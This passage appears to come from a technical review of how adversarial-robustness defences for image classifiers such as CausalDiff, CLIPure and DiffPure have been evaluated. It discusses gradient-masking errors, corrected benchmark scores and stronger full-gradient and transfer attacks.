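On an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor, CausalDiff took 4.97 seconds to classify one CIFAR-10 image. DiffPure took 2.22 seconds and an ordinary classifier took 0.011, so CausalDiff took about twice as long as DiffPure and 450 times as long as the classifier. On a newer processor, the 4090, CausalDiff took 4.88 seconds.

The paper gives the amount of computation as 16 network evaluations: five to clean the pixels, ten to find the factors s and z, and one to classify. This understates the work, because each step of the search for s and z runs the denoising network at several noise levels. The timings are consistent with this, since a search step took about eight times as long as a pixel-cleaning step.

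At this speed CausalDiff is unsuitable for reading traffic signs from a moving car. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would cover about 70 metres before the system classified one image. The slow speed also limits how well researchers can test the defence. Square Attack, one part of AutoAttack, makes up to 5,000 attempts per image in these tests. One image could take almost seven hours on a single processor, although batch processing may shorten this. Attacks that use gradients need even more computation per attempt.

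Larger images would make both problems worse. Zhang and colleagues tested CausalDiff only on 32-by-32-pixel images, not on ImageNet, the standard collection of larger photographs. CausalDiff needs a diffusion model trained from scratch with s and z, whereas a pixel purifier can use an existing one. Nguyen and colleagues report that their purifier reached 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with an l∞ limit of 4/255. The purifier took 1.08 seconds per image on an H100, a much faster processor, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for the slowest purifier they timed.

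Nguyen and colleagues call their score a record for both purification and adversarial training. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on RobustBench average 46.69% at the same limit. Their score can be a record only in a narrower comparison, such as among classifiers of similar size.

### The standing of these scores in 2026

In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with the usual l∞ limit was 73.71%. A 2024 network achieved this with 93.68% clean accuracy, after adversarial training that included 300 million synthetic images. The 2018 entry by Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy. Another network reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the best network had 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy.

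CausalDiff's scores would exceed these records by about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, but it does not appear on either list. RobustBench excludes classifiers that make random choices or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features often cause gradient masking, and CausalDiff does both. The main public ranking therefore provides no check on its scores, though its absence is not evidence that they are wrong.

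The leading adversarially trained networks also lose less clean accuracy than CausalDiff. Bunzel compared robust networks with the best undefended ones, which reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100. The ten most robust networks average 5.85 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 21.21 points lower on CIFAR-100, while CausalDiff is 9.27 and 30.46 points lower.

Reported scores for more recent pixel purifiers are close to CausalDiff's or higher. TARO, a purifier by Wesego and Rooshenas, denoises an image at two or three noise levels. It takes the overall structure from the most heavily noised copy and adds back detail from the others. One version scored 88.57% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT at the usual l∞ limit. The attack approximated the gradient through the purifier, so the score is not directly comparable with CausalDiff's 83.01%.

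TARO is also relevant to whether pixel purifiers can adapt. Its main setting controls how much detail to add back. With the setting that worked best against l∞ attacks, the basic version scored 87.04% on those attacks but 69.33% on l2 attacks. A stronger setting was better for l2 and worse for l∞, so choosing the best setting requires knowing the attack in advance. Wesego and Rooshenas then added a penalty for disagreement between the denoised copies, and the scores at the first setting rose to 87.82% on l∞ and 89.05% on l2.

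A pixel purifier can therefore do well on both attacks with a single setting and no division into S and Z. However, Wesego and Rooshenas tuned it using results from both attacks and reported no test on StAdv. The basic version also kept only 71.09% under AutoAttack with full gradients, so the PGD scores are probably too high.

Neither Wesego and Rooshenas nor Dou and colleagues include CausalDiff in their main comparisons. CausalDiff's code is public, but no independent group appears to have published a reproduction of its benchmark scores.

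## Tests by attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows a defence attacks the whole system, including the steps that clean the input. When those steps are ordinary network layers, standard software computes the gradient the attacker needs. CausalDiff and CLIPure instead run a small optimisation for every image, and computing the gradient through it takes much more computation and is easy to get wrong. A mistake in this gradient accounted for nearly all of the robustness first reported for CLIPure.

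### Gradients through an inner optimisation

A complete attack on any such defence, as on CausalDiff's latent search, needs second-order gradients for every cleaning step. Wesego and Rooshenas show that the responses of the steps multiply together, so omitting the second-order terms from each step can produce a large overall error.

For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, and each cleaning step halves any change to the first and leaves changes to the second alone. After ten steps, about a thousandth of a change to the first number survives. If the classifier responds three times as strongly to the first number as to the second, an attack that omits the second-order terms concentrates on the first, where cleaning removes nearly all of the change. Under an l2 limit, this attack does about a third as much damage as a complete attack. The error can be worse if the cleaning steps are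 large enough to overshoot. An increase can then become a decrease after an odd number of steps, so the incomplete attack changes that number in the wrong direction.

The mistake is easy to make in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. When a purifier computes the gradient for its next step, PyTorch by default returns it without a record of how it depends on the image. The create_graph option keeps that record. The purifier cleans images identically under either setting, so clean accuracy stays the same, and PyTorch raises no error. Averaging over random draws with EOT does not repair the attacker's gradient, because the same term is missing from every gradient in the average.

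An attack can still work despite the omission. If each cleaning step simply follows the gradient, the omission gives the same result as BPDA with the purifier treated as doing nothing, and BPDA has broken many defences. How much the omission matters depends on the purifier, so only a test can show it.

### CLIPure's scores and their correction

Zhang, Bi and colleagues originally reported CIFAR-10 scores of 91.1% for CLIPure-Cos and 88.0% for CLIPure-Diff, using only AutoAttack's two PGD-type attacks, for 100 steps each. On ImageNet, with an l∞ limit of 4/255, they reported 72.6% and 65.0%, while the best earlier defence in their comparison scored 59.6%. They did not test against Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

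On a dataset of car photographs, CLIPure-Diff appeared more robust at a limit of 4/255 than at 2/255. This should have raised suspicion. True robustness cannot rise with the limit, because an attacker with the larger limit can use every change that the smaller one allows. Zhang, Bi and colleagues attributed the result to the randomness of the diffusion model.

An appendix in a later revision of their paper explains the mistake. The code had left create_graph at its default, so the attacks had never computed the gradient properly through the cleaning. The table compares robust accuracy, in per cent at an l∞ limit of 8/255, from the original tests, the re-test by Wesego and Rooshenas, and the appendix's new tests. All scores are for CIFAR-10 except possibly the corrected BPDA score, for which the appendix doesn't name a dataset.

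| Test | CLIPure-Cos | CLIPure-Diff |
|---|---|---|
| Original, PGD-type attacks | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| Original, BPDA with EOT | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| Correction, Square Attack | 3.32 | 74.61 |
| Correction, BPDA | – | 0.1 |
| Wesego and Rooshenas, AutoAttack | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Under Square Attack, CLIPure-Cos scored 3.32% according to the appendix's text and 3.71% according to its table. Undefended CLIP scored 4.10% under the same attack, so CLIPure-Cos gave no protection.

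CLIPure-Diff lost 99 of 512 images to Square Attack, but almost all images to BPDA. Square Attack can expose masked gradients when it does more damage than the gradient attacks, as it did for both versions. But it searches by trial and error with a limited number of attempts, so a defence can withstand it and still be easy to beat with a usable gradient.

According to the correction, the original attacks failed because they omitted second-order terms. That cannot be the whole explanation, because BPDA also ignores those terms and still reduced CLIPure-Diff to 0.1%. Something else in how the original attacks passed gradients through the purifier must have contributed. The appendix also does not explain why BPDA with EOT originally gave 94.6%, a score that remains in the revised paper.

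### Why CLIPure-Cos did almost nothing

CLIPure-Cos turns an image's embedding towards the embedding of the text "a photo of a". Zhang, Bi and colleagues used ten steps with a step size of 30, which is very large for vectors of length 1. They explain in the appendix that the gradient of a cosine similarity is always at right angles to the vector being moved, so each step moves the embedding sideways, and an even number of steps brings it back near its starting direction.

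The arithmetic is easy to follow in two dimensions. Let u be the direction of the image, b the direction of the text, and 0.2 their cosine similarity. The first step gives

u + 30 · (b − 0.2u) = −5u + 30b

This vector is about 88 degrees from u and about 10 degrees past b. The method rescales it to length 1 and takes the next step, which moves it back past b. The result is proportional to 4.86u + 0.85b, only about 9 degrees from the embedding's starting point. After ten steps, it is about 20 degrees from the start.

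The paper's description of the method includes the rescaling, but the formula in the appendix omits it. Without rescaling, the vector would be about 29 units long after the first step, the gradient would shrink accordingly, and the second step would turn the vector by less than half a degree. The vector therefore returns to its starting direction only if it is rescaled.

After ten steps, the embedding is 0.87u + 0.35b. Each class's score is then 0.87 times its original score plus a fixed term for the similarity between its text and "a photo of a". If those similarities are nearly equal across classes, the cleaning rarely changes a label. This explains both the high clean accuracy and the lack of protection. Nine steps would have left a negative multiple of u, so image evidence for the right class would have lowered that class's score.

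Rescaling may also have disabled the original attacks. In this example, 87% of a small change in the embedding at right angles to both u and b remains after the ten steps. But if the code treats each gradient as a constant, every rescaling divides the attacker's gradient by the length of the new vector. That length is about 29 after the first step and about 5 after the second, and over all ten steps the gradient is divided by more than a trillion. Rounding can easily erase numbers that small. BPDA avoids the problem because it passes the gradient around the cleaning steps. This explanation is unconfirmed, since the correction does not report the size of the gradients.

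### What the correction still claims

The appendix describes both versions as fundamentally vulnerable to BPDA and white-box attacks, but its closing summary calls CLIPure-Diff "exceedingly robust" and says it sets a new record on 13 datasets. The claim about 13 datasets is based only on Square Attack, under which CLIPure-Diff averaged 59.89%, and the BPDA result contradicts any broader claim. The abstract still gives the original 91.1% and 72.6%.

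The comparison behind the claimed record also has a problem, because it appears to have used ordinary CLIP weights for its baselines, FARE and TeCoA. These are two versions of CLIP with adversarial training, and they averaged less than 4% under Square Attack. Their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 77.7% and 79.6% in the paper's earlier BPDA comparison, but both are 95.51% in the correction. Both also have the same clean scores as CLIPure-Cos on all 13 datasets. Networks with different training would not agree so exactly. If the new test did use ordinary CLIP weights, it doesn't show how CLIPure-Diff compares with adversarial training.

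Other results also make the low baseline scores look odd. In a comparison of CLIP defences in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), FARE kept 45.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 48.0% on clean images. That perturbation limit is half the one used for the low baseline scores, so the two results do not directly conflict.

### Re-testing diffusion purifiers

Pixel purifiers such as DiffPure are hard to test for a related reason: they run a network many times in succession. Computing an exact gradient means working back through every run, and storing all the intermediate results can take more memory than a graphics processor has. Nie and colleagues therefore approximated the gradient when they tested DiffPure.

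Du, Hill and Cai remove this obstacle in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* with a technique called gradient checkpointing:

1. Run the purifier forwards, saving only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Starting from the last step, recompute that one step from its saved image and noise, and find how its output responds to its input.
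3. Multiply this response into the gradient, discard the calculation, and move to the step before.

Recomputing steps from stored images gives an exact gradient, and the graphics processor memory required does not grow with the number of steps, but it takes extra computing time. The DiffBreak attack of Kassis, Hengartner and Yu recomputes steps this way.

Du, Hill and Cai attacked three purifiers on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ limit of 8/255, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. They compared the results with those of DiffAttack, an earlier attack that adds a substitute loss based on the purifier's intermediate images. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the defence either run once on each attacked image or averaged over 50 runs.

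| Purifier | Attack | One run | Average of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score SDE, as in DiffPure | DiffAttack | 55.49 | 61.57 |
| Score SDE, as in DiffPure | Exact gradient | 45.69 | 42.75 |
| DDPM | DiffAttack | 64.70 | 67.65 |
| DDPM | Exact gradient | 40.20 | 35.29 |
| Energy-based model | Exact gradient | 7.84 | 6.08 |

Nie and colleagues had reported 70.64% for DiffPure. The 42.75% is close to the 46.84% that Lee and Kim obtained with a different attack, so DiffPure's true robustness is more likely to be in the low forties or below. The purifier still adds some robustness, since its classifier has none without it.

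The last two columns show that averaging many runs raises accuracy under the weak attack but lowers it under the exact-gradient attack. Averaging gives the system's typical answer for an image and reduces the effect of chance. That answer is usually right under the weak attack, so averaging corrects occasional errors. After the exact-gradient attack, the typical answer is wrong for most images, and averaging removes some of the correct answers that a single run gave by luck.

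Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. Suppose a defence labels an attacked image correctly in 90% of runs. A test that runs the defence up to 20 times and counts the attack as successful after any wrong label will do so for this image about 88% of the time, even though an average over many runs would label it correctly. Du, Hill and Cai warn against counting successes this way and instead re-test the saved images separately. Their rule suits a system that can average its runs, but if a system answers after one run and lets the attacker resubmit the same image, one wrong label may be enough for the attacker.

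Researchers have also changed what the attack optimises. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), DiffHammer (2024) replaces the plain average over random draws with a loss modelled on expectation–maximisation, a statistical method for data with hidden groupings. DiffBreak (2025) limits the change to the image with a learned measure of visual similarity instead of an l∞ limit. The version Wesego and Rooshenas tested changes the image in smooth, low-frequency patterns, which a denoiser tends to leave in place because they resemble natural variation. Under this attack, DiffPure with the EDM diffusion model had 0.0% accuracy. That score can't be compared with the l∞ results because the attacker had different limits, but it is evidence against the idea that a purifier adapts to any attack.

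An attacker may not need the target's gradient. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked one purifier, a diffusion model that uses a faster denoising process called DDIM, and tested the resulting images on eight others. At a limit of 4/255, the images fooled these systems 80.4% of the time on average. The eight included DiffPure and the sample-specific noise method of Sun, Zhang and colleagues, but also much simpler defences such as blurring and JPEG compression, so the average does not show how the diffusion purifiers alone performed. All the systems shared one classifier, which the attacker knew. Still, masked gradients in the target cannot protect it from this kind of attack, so transferred images are a useful check on any purifier whose gradient is in doubt.

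### Attacks on other test-time defences for CLIP

CLIPure is one of several defences that try to protect CLIP without retraining it. Many of them measure the incoming image to decide whether to intervene. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) reports that six recent defences fail under basic adaptive attacks. According to the paper, all six share a weakness because they rely on the measurement being different for clean and attacked images. The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD, creates images that violate this assumption without needing the full gradient through the defence. It lowered robustness across 13 datasets.

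CLIPure's reliance on a likelihood gap between clean and attacked embeddings is open to the same kind of attack.

Defenders have found similar problems in one another's work. TTC, or test-time counterattack, alters the incoming image to try to undo the attack. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports that TTC's accuracy fell from 40.9% on clean images to 2.7% under PGD and 0.3% under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 4/255. When PGD was targeted at a particular wrong label, TTC kept 25.4% accuracy. Testing with only the targeted version would have suggested that TTC keeps more than half of its accuracy under attack.

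*ATAC* (2025) tests its own defence and TTC against two strategies. For ATAC, the "Avoid" strategy tries to fool CLIP without triggering the correction, while the "Lure" strategy tries to fool it through the correction. Both defences lost most of their robustness at 4/255, though ATAC kept significantly more than TTC. Avoid was less effective than Lure against both defences, possibly because it has to mislead the classifier and control the trigger within the same small perturbation limit.

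A fixed intervention strength is a problem here, as it is for pixel purifiers. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that TTE, another test-time defence, had the highest clean accuracy in its comparison, but that TTE's accuracy under attack fell below 10% by a perturbation limit of 4/255. ReACT-CLIP is meant to work without being told the attack's strength. Its results at strengths it wasn't calibrated for are encouraging, but testing with a stronger attack of the same kind doesn't show how it would perform against an attack designed around the defence.

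### The reply from test-time optimisation

Wesego and Rooshenas accept these criticisms of past testing but defend optimisation at test time. Their purifier, TARO, edits the image to bring it closer to a target made from denoised copies. In each step the code treats that target as fixed, which could hide part of the gradient, so they repeated the attack without treating it as fixed. Robust accuracy fell only from 88.57% to 87.13% for one version of TARO and from 88.27% to 86.51% for another.

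This check is weaker than it looks, because in both cases the attack approximated the gradient through the cleaning steps. The second version scored 71.09% under AutoAttack with full gradients, about 17 points below its score with approximated gradients, although the attacks and test images also differed.

The other purifiers did not follow this pattern. AAOpt, an earlier method by the same researchers, scored 85.12% with the approximate gradient and 85.54% with the full one. TARO combined with AAOpt rose from 86.91% to 87.50%, and Score-Opt, which only follows a diffusion model's estimate of what is probable, rose from 64.96% to 74.22%. The small differences are within sampling error, but Score-Opt's nine-point rise under a supposedly stronger attack is hard to explain by chance. An exact gradient through a long, noisy optimisation may vary too much between random draws to guide an attack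 well. If so, a convincing test still needs the complete gradient, but using it is not enough to make the test strong.

The two purifiers that scored above 85%, AAOpt and the combined method, both use a second model trained on generated attacks to recognise adversarial changes. The two that rely only on a diffusion model of clean images scored below 75%. This matters for unseen attacks, because some of the strongest evidence for test-time optimisation comes from defences whose training included attacks.

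AAOpt and the combined method also withstood DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, scoring 85.41% and 90.10% in three trials of 64 images each. This attack differs considerably from ordinary l∞ changes, so the result is some evidence that robustness can carry over to other kinds of attack. Images made to fool DiffPure rarely fooled the AAOpt-based systems, which scored 93.2% and 94.7%. The weaknesses that Wang, Zheng and colleagues found across purifiers may therefore not extend to these methods.

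### What is known about CausalDiff

None of these re-evaluations included CausalDiff, and its experiments section has no notice like CLIPure's. A mistake in one defence's test code is not evidence of a mistake in another's, even when the two share several authors, so CausalDiff's scores have to be judged on its own tests.

The white-box attacks by Zhang and colleagues backpropagated through the whole system. The public code should show whether the attacks kept the second-order terms when computing the gradient inside the search.

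Zhang and colleagues tested CausalDiff with all four parts of AutoAttack, including Square Attack, which was left out of the original CLIPure test. The l∞ attack reduced the number of correct labels from 462 to 425 out of 512, so Square Attack can account for at most 37 of the errors. CLIPure-Cos would have failed this test badly. CLIPure-Diff did much better but still had almost no robustness to BPDA, so withstanding Square Attack rules out the most obvious kind of gradient masking but not every kind.

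CausalDiff's own BPDA score was 88.48%, a loss of only nine images. Zhang and colleagues do not say which steps the attack replaced, and the interpretation of the score depends on this. If BPDA treated both the pixel cleaning and the latent search as doing nothing, it followed the encoder's gradient. AutoAttack succeeds on every image against the encoder alone, so the score would suggest that the other stages reverse most attacks aimed at the encoder. If BPDA replaced only the pixel cleaning, it still relied on the gradient through the latent search, and any fault in that gradient would have affected this score as well.

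AutoAttack succeeded on at least 28 images where BPDA failed. This is mildly reassuring, because an attack with useless gradients might be expected to do worse than BPDA. But Square Attack, which uses no gradients, could account for some or all of the 28. Counting the images each part of AutoAttack succeeded on would help to interpret the score. If most of the successes came from Square Attack after the gradient attacks had failed, gradient masking would be the likely cause of those failures.

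Another gap in the tests is their handling of randomness. CausalDiff draws new noise while cleaning the image and again while searching for s and z. Zhang and colleagues mention averaging over random draws for the BPDA test but not for AutoAttack. Without averaging, a gradient attack follows the noise of one run, and the next run uses different noise. Randomness also affects Square Attack, which keeps a change to the image when the classifier's output gets worse, so chance variation can make it keep a useless change or reject a useful one.

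A researcher could check the gradient directly by fixing the random numbers, changing an image very slightly in some direction, and comparing the actual change in the class scores with the change that the gradient predicts. Each comparison takes two or three runs of about five seconds. If the predictions were consistently wrong, the white-box scores would not be evidence of robustness. If the predictions were right, the next step would be an attack with the exact gradient averaged over many random draws. Checkpointing should make this attack feasible, because the search needs to save only s, z and the noise at each of its ten steps and can recompute the rest, although second-order gradients add to the computation.

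An attacker could also avoid differentiating through the search. To make a horse image look like a deer to the defence, the attacker could take an s that represents a deer and alter the horse's pixels so that the denoising network predicts the noise better when given that s, and so that the encoder's initial estimate moves towards it. Both goals need only ordinary gradients. The search would then start near the wrong answer and be less likely to leave it. Like CLIP-MAD, this attack targets the assumption behind the defence. CausalDiff assumes that the true factors explain an image better than false ones. Zhang and colleagues do not report an attack of this kind.
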